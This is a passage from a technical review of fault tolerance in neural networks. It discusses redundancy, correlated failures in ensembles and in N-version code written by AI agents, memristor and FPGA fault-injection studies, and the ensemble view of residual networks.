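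The gap between the error on a typical input and on the worst input depends on the activation function. El Mhamdi and colleagues generated random networks with four layers of four neurons and tried every combination of crashes. With ReLU, which passes on positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, the most damaging set of crashes caused about a hundred times as much error on the worst input as on the average input. With sigmoid functions the two errors were close, because a sigmoid flattens out and cannot pass on a large change. The researchers also trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to read digits and tried every set of up to five crashes on 60,000 images, which took about 100 billion runs and two months. The average-weight estimate stayed above the measured average error, but tests on networks this small are weak evidence about large ones.

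Adding neurons to a layer can make the loss from random crashes more predictable, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose a layer's output is the plain average of n neurons that each output 1, and each neuron crashes with a small probability q. The output drops by q on average for any n, while its variance is about q/n. If the next layer uses only one of the n neurons, the variance stays at about q. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* proves that the variance also falls as 1/n in deeper networks, provided that crashes are rare and neighbouring neurons compute similar things. One narrow layer can still be a single point of failure, however wide the others are.

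### Copying hidden units

Since similar neurons can compensate for one another, an engineer might copy the hidden units of a trained network and have the next layer add up the copies. Phatak and Koren analysed this approach in *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets* (1995), for units and connections that get permanently stuck. They proved that a network needs at least threefold redundancy to tolerate every possible single fault, and most networks need much more.

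A small example suggests why. Suppose an output neuron outputs yes if its total input is positive, and hidden units output values between −1 and 1. A hidden unit with weight w should output 1 but gets stuck at −1, which lowers the total by 2w. If the total was originally m, making g copies of every hidden unit raises it to gm, while one stuck copy still lowers it by 2w. The answer stays the same if g is greater than 2w/m. When this unit alone determines the total, m equals w and three copies are enough. But if other units nearly cancel its contribution, so that m is only 0.2w, the network needs eleven.

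A majority vote among three complete networks avoids this problem, because the size of the faulty network's error doesn't affect the vote. Phatak and Koren concluded that conventional triple modular redundancy is the best way to achieve complete tolerance in most networks. They also found that networks had good partial tolerance even without copies, and that the first round of copying improved it more than any later round. This is consistent with summing the copies' outputs, where losing the only copy of a unit removes all of its contribution, losing one of two removes half, and losing one of three removes a third.

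### Failures with a common cause

The voting probabilities above assume that members fail independently. In practice, members often share something, such as a processor, a power supply, training examples or the program that prepares their inputs. If a particle strikes shared circuitry, one fault can produce several wrong votes. Training members jointly can also make them depend on one another.

Suppose each member is still right 90% of the time, but half of its failures now have a common cause: on 5% of occasions, all the members fail together. On the other 95%, they fail independently, and each is right with probability r = 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. The three-way vote is then right with probability

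0.95 × (3r² − 2r³) ≈ 0.95 × 0.992 ≈ 0.942.

The error rate is 5.8%, about twice the 2.8% for independent members. Five members reach 94.9% accuracy, and adding more never raises it above 95%. Five independent members would reach 99.1%, and adding more could bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%.

Averaging has a similar limit. If each member's error has variance σ² and every pair of members has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

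σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

With ρ = 0.2, averaging ten members reduces the variance to 28% of a single member's, but even infinitely many would leave 20%. A median doesn't help either if most members are wrong in the same direction.

Software engineers faced this problem before neural networks were common. In 1978, Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities. The programmers did not communicate, yet their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

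As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Eckhardt and Lee showed that separate development cannot guarantee independence even in theory. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

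E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Independence would give only the first term. The versions are therefore independent overall only if every input is equally hard.

Voting can help much less when some inputs are harder than others for every version. Suppose each version fails on 91% of hard inputs, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 1% of the rest. A single version is right 90% of the time, as before, but a vote among three is right only about 90.2% of the time, instead of the 97.2% expected if failures were independent. Voting almost eliminates the errors on easy inputs but makes errors on hard ones slightly more common. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, since several classifiers are likely to misclassify a blurred photograph whatever their starting weights. Littlewood and Miller later argued that different methods of development can help, because what is hard for one method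 may be easy for another.

### Shared errors in image recognition

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how much the errors of different networks overlap. They ran up to five object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong label or report something that isn't there. For each combination of detectors, they calculated the share of items that at least one detector got right and the share that all of them did. A vote cannot correct an error that every detector makes, and it should never reject an object that every detector finds. The reliability of any vote should therefore lie between these two shares.

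| Detectors | At least one right | All right | Score when half or more must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 |

The last column is mean average precision, a standard measure that reflects both missed and false detections, so its values are not directly comparable with those in the other two columns. Each new detector raised the limit on what a vote could achieve, but by less each time, and the actual score went up and down. The best single detector scored 0.588, and under this voting rule only the group of four beat it. The fifth detector was the weakest, scoring 0.427 on its own, and adding it lowered the group's score.

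Models with similar designs shared more errors. YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n, two generations of one family, were both wrong on 15.1% of items, and at least one was wrong on 25.5%. Their individual error rates therefore add up to 40.6%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most 4.1% of items. Choosing different architectures removed much of the overlap, but even the most complementary pair, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7.1% of items, nearly twice the maximum of 3.9% expected under independence.

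Nagao and Machida also gave one detector the views of five cameras mounted side by side. The share of items it got right from at least one camera rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but the score under the same voting rule fell from 0.522 to 0.374. The outer cameras captured the objects in the central view poorly, and one scored only 0.206 alone. The harm from these weak members outweighed the benefit of diversity. All these detectors were intact, so the experiment measured ordinary mistakes rather than the effect of faults. Overlap between the detectors' mistakes still matters for fault tolerance, because an intact detector cannot compensate for a broken one on objects that both would have missed.

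Ensemble members usually learn from the same examples, so faulty training data could produce common-cause failures. *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) tested ensembles whose training examples had wrong labels, were missing or were duplicated. It started a line of research that has largely favoured ensembles. *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) reports that faulty data can greatly reduce the accuracy of single models, while ensembles with simple majority voting can retain theirs. *ReMlX* (2025), from the same group, attributes this resilience to members relying on different features of the input, and adds that the amount of diversity varies between ensembles.

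This is consistent with the theory if the wrong labels are scattered at random. Each member may then learn different errors from the same bad examples, and the others can outvote it. Voting cannot correct a systematic error, however. If every picture of one road sign carries the label of another, all the members will learn the same mistake.

### Programs written by coding agents

Researchers can find out why several versions of a program fail together more easily than they can with networks, because they can read the code. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. As in the original, each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor, based on a set of radar points and geometric conditions. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions. Of these, 48 passed a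 screening of 200 test cases and were then tested on one million random inputs.

Twenty-seven versions made no errors. The others often failed together. At least two versions were wrong on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap. There were 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions had failures, and in 81 of these pairs the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

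Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line.

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and counted a group as failing whenever at least two of its members failed. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. No failures occurred in 56% of single versions and 68% of groups.

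However, much of the drop in the average came from one very bad version. Its 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48 versions, and in any group of three, the other two members could outvote it on most of them. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each, and voting reduced failures by only about a quarter compared with that average. By a rough estimate from the published counts, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million, instead of 131, if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates.

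The groups' failures were also nearly all-or-nothing. About 5,450 groups failed at least once, averaging 416 failures each. Voting removed mistakes made by only one version, but not the one that many versions shared. Ron and colleagues tested a single specification and did not simulate crashes or hardware faults, so their results apply to design errors.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on a broader set of tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, and the researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

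Nogueira and colleagues judged these gains against an estimate of what voting would have achieved if the programs' failures had been independent. Groups of three realized 43% of that gain, and groups of five 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing programming languages made less difference than mixing models, and varying the instructions to the model made hardly any.

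Programs that failed on different inputs sometimes failed for the same reason. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 distinct patterns of failure, but most of these patterns arose because the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. A count of shared failures can therefore underestimate how much the versions have in common.

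The most reliable pair of models in the study, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97% with three-way voting, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Most of the twelve models were small or dated, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones. But in any ensemble, if one member is known to be much better than the rest, giving the others an equal vote can reduce accuracy.

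## Do separately trained networks cover for a failed member?

In experiments on real circuits, separately trained networks have covered almost completely for a failed member when only one member failed and the combiner left it out. Covering is harder when every member is partly defective, as in some experimental hardware, because no member is intact. The ensemble can then help only by avoiding the defective parts or averaging out the damage.

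### Shallow networks in place of a deep one

Gao, Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning* (2022). They wanted the protection of TMR without three full copies of a deep network, so they replaced ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers, with an ensemble of shallower networks. These had 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, and each ensemble combined three or all four of them. Every network learned to sort small photographs into ten categories from the same 50,000 examples.

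The networks ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A configuration memory holds the circuit plan, so a flipped bit there changes the circuit until someone reloads the plan. The chip also used the same circuits for every layer of a network, so a single fault could corrupt calculations throughout the network.

Gao and colleagues injected faults using a processor on the same board, which stopped the network's clock, flipped one configuration bit and restarted the clock. They did this for each of the 355,349 bits that define one arithmetic unit, and compared the output of every layer on a reference image with the fault-free output. For about 31% of the bits, the flip changed an output, and they called these bits critical. They then flipped each critical bit again and classified 4,000 test images. The campaign would have taken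 more than three years on one board, so they ran 20 boards in parallel and finished in two months.

Single networks often stayed accurate despite a fault. For the ResNets with 20 to 56 layers, about 70% of the critical bits left accuracy above 85%. But 12 to 13% of them, or about 4% of all the bits in the unit, reduced it to about 10%, the level of guessing. For ResNet-110, only 4.5% of critical bits reduced accuracy that far. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to that network's larger accelerator, which does four times as many multiplications in parallel, so each piece of its circuitry computes a smaller share of the outputs.

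With no faults, the ensembles reached about 94% accuracy, compared with 92.67% for ResNet-110. With a critical bit flipped in one member, accuracy stayed above 90% in almost every case. In 96% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the combination, the ensemble was more accurate than ResNet-110 protected by TMR. When one member was made to hang or finish too early, the ensembles stayed above 93%.

A single fault usually lowers the ensemble's accuracy a little and does not lower TMR's, but the ensemble remains more accurate because it started higher. Its advantage therefore comes from combining different networks, but it tolerates the fault itself slightly less well than TMR does. All these tests involved one fault at a time, so they do not show what happens when two members fail together.

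### How the combiner excludes a faulty member

In normal operation, the combiner adds up the members' scores for each category and picks the category with the highest total. Gao and colleagues gave it two ways to detect a failed member. One is a timer that checks whether each member's output arrives within its usual time window. If the output comes too early, too late or not at all, the combiner leaves that member's scores out of the total.

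Wrong answers need a different check, because a faulty member may deliver them on time. A counter records how many times in a row each member's choice has differed from the ensemble's, and the combiner drops a member once its count passes four. This threshold came from tests on damaged versions of ResNet-20. Versions that were still 90% accurate never gave more than three wrong answers in a row, while badly damaged ones gave long runs of them.

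A lower threshold would exclude healthy members for ordinary mistakes, and a higher one would leave a faulty member in the total for longer. The best threshold probably depends on the task. The test images were unrelated, but successive video frames are similar, so a healthy network could make the same mistake many times in a row. The method also assumes that the ensemble's answer is usually right, which may not hold if several members are faulty.

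A fault in the combiner can disable the ensemble even when all three networks are working. Of the 27,385 configuration bits that define the combiner, 4,255 were critical, and about 20% of these (roughly 850) could each cut the ensemble's accuracy below 40%. Nearly all these severe faults left the output stuck at the first category, for an accuracy of about 10%. Most other faults in the combiner were mild. About 80% of its circuitry identifies faulty members, and a fault there may wrongly exclude a healthy member, which does little harm.

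Gao and colleagues solved the problem by duplicating the combiner. Both copies receive the same scores, and each outputs a category and its total score. If the categories differ, a small final circuit picks the one with the higher total. With this protection, accuracy stayed at 94% whichever critical bit they flipped. A disagreement between two copies normally reveals an error but not which copy is wrong. Here the faulty copy could be identified by its lower total, because every fault that changed the category also lowered the total. The circuit could pick the wrong category if a fault raised the total instead.

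Duplicating the combiner adds little hardware because it is so small. The arithmetic units of three members contain more than 150 times as many configuration bits as the combiner, so a random fault is far more likely to hit a member than the combiner.

### Diversity against overlap

An ensemble gains accuracy when its members make different mistakes, but one member can cover for another only on inputs that both get right. Gao and colleagues identify this as one of two main differences between an ensemble designed for accuracy and one designed for reliability. The other is that an ensemble designed for reliability needs simple members, so that it has less overhead than triple modular redundancy (TMR).

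An example shows the conflict between diversity and overlap. Suppose three members answer 100 yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each gets 90 right. They might all miss the same ten questions, or each might miss a different ten. If one member stops, the other two decide, and a coin toss settles any disagreement.

| Members' mistakes | All working | One stopped | One always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
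| All the same | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All different | 100 | 90 | 80 |

If the members all make identical mistakes, as in TMR, the ensemble is only as accurate as a single member, and one member failing doesn't change that. If their mistakes are entirely different, the ensemble has a perfect score while all three work. The score drops to 80 if one member is always wrong, because the other two must then both be right, and excluding the bad member raises it back to 90. Detecting faults therefore helps a diverse ensemble more.

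Gao and colleagues aimed for partial similarity. Their networks use the same kind of building block and learned from the same pictures, but their different depths lead them to extract different features. The researchers measured diversity as the share of images that one of two classifiers gets right and the other gets wrong. This measure explained two surprising results. ResNet-56 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-44, but adding ResNet-44 to the 20- and 32-layer networks gave the better ensemble because its mistakes overlapped less with theirs. With no faults, the combination of the 32-, 44- and 56-layer networks was also more accurate than all four networks together.

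The four-member ensemble did best under faults, however. It beat TMR-protected ResNet-110 in 99.8% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the combination of 32-, 44- and 56-layer networks. That combination was more accurate without faults, so selecting by fault-free accuracy would have picked the less reliable ensemble.

Nagao and Machida, who studied the ordinary mistakes of object detectors, consider a group ideal if at least one member is right on nearly every object but all members are right together on relatively few. In their view, full agreement suggests that the extra members are redundant, but that redundancy is useful for fault tolerance.

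Training can also set the balance directly. Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues (2025), in *MEL*, trained small backup networks for edge servers, which sit close to users and fail more often than large data centres. With two backups, training minimizes

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₁₂L₁₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the errors of the backups when they work alone and L₁₂ is the error of a combined network that uses the internal signals of both. A larger λ₁₂ encourages the backups to differ so that they complement each other, while larger values of λ₁ and λ₂ make each better on its own. Two identical backups would be no better together than one. An ensemble 40% of the size of the original network performed about as well as the original, and kept 95.6% of its own accuracy after failures. An ensemble that was right 90% of the time would thus fall to about 86%. The system has to know which server has failed, so the result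 applies to crashes and not to silent errors.

### Restoring a corrupted network

Excluding a member leaves the ensemble with less protection against the next fault. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) added a way to restore the excluded member. Its system averages the outputs of two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. One corrupted network can ruin the average, so the system must identify the faulty one, which it can't do by majority vote with only two members.

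It does this with a third set of stored numbers. For every pair of corresponding weights θ₁ and θ₂, the system stores their sum,

δ = θ₁ + θ₂.

Suppose the weights are 0.3 and 0.5, so their sum, δ, is 0.8. If a bit flip changes the 0.3 to 0.6, the sum no longer matches δ. The system then adds up all the weights in that layer of each network and compares the totals with stored checksums. This shows that the first network is faulty, and 0.8 − 0.5 recovers the original 0.3. If both networks pass the check, the fault must be in δ, and the system recalculates it.

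While one network is faulty, the other produces the output alone, without interruption. Accuracy drops briefly because the two networks' outputs cannot be averaged. The system detects the fault but delays restoring the faulty network until it has spare time between inputs. The healthy network works as before and does not adapt to compensate for the fault.

Rajagede and colleagues flipped random bits in stored weights on a small edge computer, at rates from 10^-7 to 10^-5 per bit. They mainly compared NAPER with triple modular redundancy (TMR), which kept its accuracy at all these rates. NAPER was about 40% faster than TMR, both with and without faults, largely because it checks two networks with one comparison, while TMR needs two comparisons. Detecting a fault could take up to 20 times as long as correcting it, so checking affects speed more than repair does.

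The time saved also improved accuracy. With a limit of 200 milliseconds per answer, TMR had time only for a smaller network, which scored around 67% on a task with 100 categories. NAPER scored about 74%, close to the nearly 75% of an unprotected network. Across the tasks and models, NAPER's accuracy was 4.2% higher than TMR's at the tightest deadline. As with Gao's ensembles, this advantage existed before any fault occurred.

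A second comparison used the ResNet-20, -32 and -44 ensemble without detection or recovery. The ensemble was the fastest scheme and met every deadline, but it lost accuracy as flips accumulated, so averaging alone was not enough. This is not evidence against the original design, because its combiner excludes failing members, although excluding them would not have reversed the damage either.

NAPER can restore a layer only if the fault is confined to one of three sets of numbers: the first network's weights, the second's, or the sums. At the highest fault rate, 10^-5, a layer with 10,000 weights of 32 bits would have about three flipped bits per set on average. If the flips struck all three sets independently, at least two sets would almost certainly be damaged, and NAPER could not restore the layer. At 10^-7, the chance of damage to two or more sets would be only about 0.3%. Frequent checks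 are therefore important because they catch flips before they accumulate.

### Averaging when every member is defective

Memristors are the programmable devices in the resistive memory described earlier. A grid of them, called a crossbar, can do a network's arithmetic directly. Each input is a voltage, and each weight is a conductance, the inverse of resistance. The current through a device is the product of the two, and the currents add up along a shared wire. Some devices get stuck at one resistance. Devices also differ slightly from one another and their resistance fluctuates, so every network on such a chip is somewhat inaccurate.

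In *Committee machines*, Joksas, Freitas and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of networks with hardware faults and averaged their outputs. Each network had one hidden layer of 25 neurons and classified handwritten digits. The faults came from measurements of a real array of 8,192 devices and included stuck devices, variation between devices and wire resistance. A single network had a median accuracy of about 95.9% in ordinary software and 91.0% with the faults. A committee of five faulty networks reached 95.7%.

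This is almost a full recovery, but the two accuracies are not quite comparable because committees of different networks also correct ordinary mistakes. Five fault-free networks would probably have scored above 95.9%. With two other memristor materials, whose faults did less harm, committees of five reached 96.5% and 96.7%, higher than a single software network.

Networks that start with the same weights can also help, because different devices fail in each one and some of the resulting errors cancel in the average. But such a committee almost never does better than the original software network, because all its members share the original's mistakes. Joksas and colleagues therefore used separately trained members, which can compensate for each other's mistakes as well as for device failures.

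Joksas and colleagues chose the members at random and excluded none of them, so the gain came from averaging. They suggested that operators could switch off a member whose accuracy had become unacceptable. A less drastic option is to give weak members less weight in the average. When Joksas and colleagues optimized the weights numerically, accuracy stayed effectively the same. But a 2023 paper by Kaleem, Cai and colleagues, *A Survey of Ensemble Methods for Mitigating Memristive Neural Network Non-idealities*, reported gains of 6.5% and 6.6% from two weighted methods on handwritten digits, and found them more effective than plain averaging or voting.

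The disagreement may reflect how much the members differed in quality, since weighting helps little if all are equally bad. Weighting is also difficult in practice because engineers can set the weights only after building the hardware and measuring each network, and the devices may change later.

Unequal weights also make some members' failures more harmful than others'. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) injected faults into malware detectors, most of them classical classifiers such as decision trees. Ensembles of ten with equal votes had a smaller share of seriously harmful faults than single detectors in 26 of 27 comparisons. Ensembles with unequal votes had a larger share than single detectors in two comparisons.

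### Excluding bad parts or averaging over them

Some of the clearest evidence on excluding failed members comes from copies of a single trained network. In *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance*, Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2024) wrote each layer of a network onto a chip several times. The devices that produce one output form a row, and a row counts as defective if any of its devices is stuck. For each output, the system ignores the defective rows and averages the currents from a chosen number of good ones. The rows used for different outputs can come from different parts of the chip, so no copy of the layer has to be free of defects.

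The three-layer network had only 138 weights. It had to classify points by which part of a yin-yang symbol they belonged to, and then learn a shifted version of the task without forgetting the original.

Yousuf and colleagues simulated devices that either worked perfectly or were stuck. One good row per output was then enough, without averaging. The network matched its software accuracy with up to 35% of devices stuck. At 40%, the search for good rows sometimes failed for the largest layer, and accuracy fell well below that of a simple linear classifier. If the working parts are accurate, then, excluding the faulty ones can provide the entire benefit, as long as enough good parts remain.

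The real chip gave a different result, because its working devices varied. With one good row per output, average accuracy was 61%, worse than the linear classifier. Averaging three good rows raised it to 72%, within one percentage point of the software network, and using more than three helped very little more. All of these rows had already passed the test for stuck devices, so the 11-point gain came from averaging. The 2025 journal version, *Layer ensemble averaging for fault tolerance in memristive neural networks*, reports the same improvement.

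Excluding whole rows becomes impractical when the rows are long. In the largest layer of this network, each output depends on 12 weights. If 35% of devices are stuck, a random row of 12 has no stuck devices with probability 0.65^12, or about 0.6%, and the system has to search the chip for such rows. With 784 devices in a row, as in a simple network that recognizes digits, about one row in 2,600 would be intact if even 1% of devices were stuck.

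Averaging can still help in that case. In *XBTorch*, which presents software for simulating memristor networks, Yousuf, Glasmann and colleagues (2026) tested the same technique on a digit-reading network with 784 inputs, averaging across the copies of each layer. With 20% of devices stuck, more copies raised accuracy from under 40% to over 80%, within 5% of the result with no stuck devices. The chance of a row having no defects was about 10^-76 (0.8^784), so the improvement must have come from averaging over damaged copies.

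A short calculation suggests why this works. The chip represents each weight as the difference between two conductances, G₊ − G₋. Suppose a share s of devices is stuck, with an average conductance of m, and the faults strike both devices of a pair equally. Averaged over many copies, the two conductances become (1 − s)G₊ + sm and (1 − s)G₋ + sm. The terms in m cancel, which leaves

(1 − s)(G₊ − G₋).

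With 20% of devices stuck, every weight, averaged over many copies, shrinks to about 80% of its proper value. In a single copy, 36% of the weights have at least one stuck device, and their errors are scattered at random. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor preserves their relative sizes, so it should distort the network's decisions much less than these random errors do. With only a few copies, some of the random error remains.

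The two effects are harder to tell apart for separately trained networks on ordinary chips. Gao and colleagues tested their members' faults with both checks in place, so their results do not show how much accuracy averaging alone would have preserved. A member that hangs must be excluded because it has no output to average. Among faults that produce wrong answers, they argue that the most damaging are also the easiest to catch, because they cause long runs of mismatches. The counter may miss milder faults, and the other members then have to outweigh the faulty one.

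### What the protection costs

The schemes use different resources, so no single figure can rank them. The table compares each with the unprotected network it replaces or copies.

| Scheme | Cost compared with the unprotected network | Result under faults |
|---|---|---|
| TMR of ResNet-110 | About three times all resources | 92.67%, unchanged by one fault |
| Three ResNets (Gao and colleagues) | 1.7 times the logic and registers, 0.75 times the multipliers, 1.19 times the on-chip memory | Above 90% after almost any single critical flip |
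| NAPER (Rajagede and colleagues) | Three times the memory, but about 40% less time than TMR | Accuracy recovers after each repair |
| Five-network committee (Joksas and colleagues) | Five times the memristors | 95.7%, against 91.0% for one faulty network |
| Layer ensemble averaging on a chip (Yousuf and colleagues) | At least three times the memristors | 72%, against 61% with one good row per output |

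In tests by Rajagede and colleagues, the method that needed the least extra memory used a single network rather than an ensemble. It kept checksums for the network and reloaded damaged layers from disk. This added less than 2% to memory use, but the system missed some deadlines while reloading. A system that can tolerate a short pause and has a safe place to keep a clean copy may not need a second network to survive flipped bits in its weights.

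Gao and colleagues could not fit TMR of ResNet-110 on their chip, so they built one copy and gave the voter stored fault-free outputs in place of the other two. Three copies of ResNet-20 did fit and used slightly fewer hardware resources than the ensemble of three different networks, but their accuracy was only 90.7%, more than three percentage points below the ensemble's.

A committee also uses more hardware than one network, so Joksas and colleagues compared committees with single larger networks that used the same number of memristors. Accounting only for stuck devices and variation between devices, they found that two networks with 25 hidden neurons each were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate than one with 50, and four with 50 each were about 1.5 points more accurate than one with 200. The likely reason is that accuracy levels off as a network grows, so the last hundred neurons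 add little to a 200-neuron network but can form two more committee members. When the original network was very small and the faults were mild, however, the single network was sometimes more accurate.

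## Does a residual network survive the loss of layers because it acts as an ensemble?

A residual network can usually lose one of its middle layers with little damage, even though nobody trained it as an ensemble. One explanation is that its residual connections create a huge number of paths from input to output, which back one another up like ensemble members. Experiments support part of this explanation. The layers add their outputs to a shared sum, and in some parts of a network they depend little on one another. But the number of paths does not predict how much damage a deletion does, and some layers perform computations that the others cannot replace.

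### The unraveled view

Residual networks for images consist of blocks, each made up of a few layers with one residual connection around them. If f_i is the function that block i computes, the block receives y_(i−1) and passes on

y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1)).

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded this for three blocks until only the input y_0 was left. If u stands for f_1(y_0), which is what the first block adds, the outputs of the three blocks are

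y_1 = y_0 + u,

y_2 = y_0 + u + f_2(y_0 + u),

y_3 = y_0 + u + f_2(y_0 + u) + f_3(y_0 + u + f_2(y_0 + u)).

This expanded form is called the unraveled view. At each block the signal can go through f_i or bypass it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One path bypasses every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2^n.

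The paths through a residual network come in pairs that differ only in whether they go through block 2 or skip it. Deleting block 2 removes the path in each pair that goes through it, so exactly half of the paths remain. The same holds for any other block. A network without residual connections has only one path, and deleting any layer removes it.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested the idea on a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, which sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, an image network without residual connections. They gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them.

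Removing any single layer raised the VGG's error rate to about 90%, no better than guessing. In the residual network, removing a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The error rose modestly when the removed block was a downsampling block, where the network shrinks its grid of image positions and records more features at each one. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, showed a similar pattern.

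Next, Veit and colleagues removed several blocks at random. The error rose smoothly with the number removed, from about 0.06 in the intact network to around 0.2 after 10 deletions. The error had more than tripled by then, though they describe the loss up to that point as slight. After 20 deletions, the network's performance had dropped severely.

In a third experiment they swapped random pairs of blocks, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. Some blocks then ran before others whose output they had received in training. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering.

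Veit and colleagues took the smooth decline as a sign of an ensemble, whose performance depends gradually on its number of members. Ten deletions leave 2^44 of the 2^54 paths, about one in a thousand. Most of the lost paths are long ones, because a path survives only if it avoids every deleted block. If d of n blocks are gone, the share of paths through x blocks that survives is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x),

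where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. For the 54-block network, this gives:

| Blocks on the path | 1 deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | almost none |

A typical path goes through about 27 blocks, but Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These make up only 0.45% of all paths. They argue that these short paths are the effective ones and that enough of them remain after ten deletions.

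A network trained with only 23 of its 54 blocks active at a time, much as in the training method stochastic depth, had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% after ordinary training. Long paths are therefore unnecessary in training. This result does not show how much each path contributes to the output of a finished network, which matters more when a block fails.

### What a path count leaves out

Paths can differ greatly in how much they contribute to the output. Suppose each of three residual blocks computes f(x) = 0.1x. With an input of 1, the path that bypasses every block contributes 1, the one-block paths 0.1 each, the two-block paths 0.01 each, and the three-block path 0.001, for a total of 1.331. Deleting one block removes four of the eight paths but lowers the output only to 1.21, a loss of 9%.

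If each block instead outputs a full copy of its input, so f(x) = x, all eight paths carry 1, and deleting one block halves the output from 8 to 4. Both networks lose half their paths, but the first one's output changes less because each of its blocks adds little to the signal. The same reasoning applies to the downsampling blocks. Deleting one does more harm than deleting any other block, even though it closes no more paths.

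Real blocks are also nonlinear, so the network's output is not a sum of separate path outputs. For example, a block might subtract 5 from its input and output the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Given 3 from one path and 4 from another, it would output 0 for each if it handled them separately, but it receives their sum, 7, and outputs 2. Removing an earlier block therefore changes what the remaining paths contribute.

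The paths also share weights. A network with 54 blocks has about 1.8 × 10^16 paths but only 54 sets of block weights, and half of the paths use each set. A defective block is therefore a common-cause failure for half of the paths. Deleting a block is mild compared with corrupting it, which could add an enormous number to the sum.

A more careful version of the ensemble view treats the blocks, rather than the paths, as members. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply the output of each block F_i by a factor λ and expand the whole network in powers of λ. For an input z, the result is

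z + λ Σ_i F_i(z) + λ² Σ_(i<j) F′_j(z) F_i(z) + …

The first sum resembles a true ensemble because its n terms are single-block networks that all take the same input. The second contains interactions between blocks. Each term F′_j(z) F_i(z) is approximately how much block j's output changes because of what block i added before it. With 54 blocks, the first sum has 54 terms and the second has 1,431. Deleting a block removes one term from the first and 53 from the second, less than 4% of the terms in each.

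If the interactions are small, the network behaves much like a sum of independent blocks, and losing one block does little harm. But ordinary residual networks have λ = 1, so the formula does not guarantee small interactions. Dherin and Munn see their theorem as confirming the ensemble view but acknowledge that the analogy is inexact because the paths share weights.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes networks whose blocks each contain several residual functions in parallel. One with 14 layers and ten functions per block misclassified 6.42% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights. Another, with eight layers and 23 functions per block, misclassified 7.37%. Parallel functions can therefore provide most of the accuracy that depth provides. But the comparison used newly trained networks, so it does not show that the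 blocks of an existing deep network can replace one another.

### A running estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose a competing explanation. They divide a residual network into stages, with a new stage starting wherever the size of the representation changes. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, such as simple shapes. The later blocks improve the estimate without changing what each feature represents.

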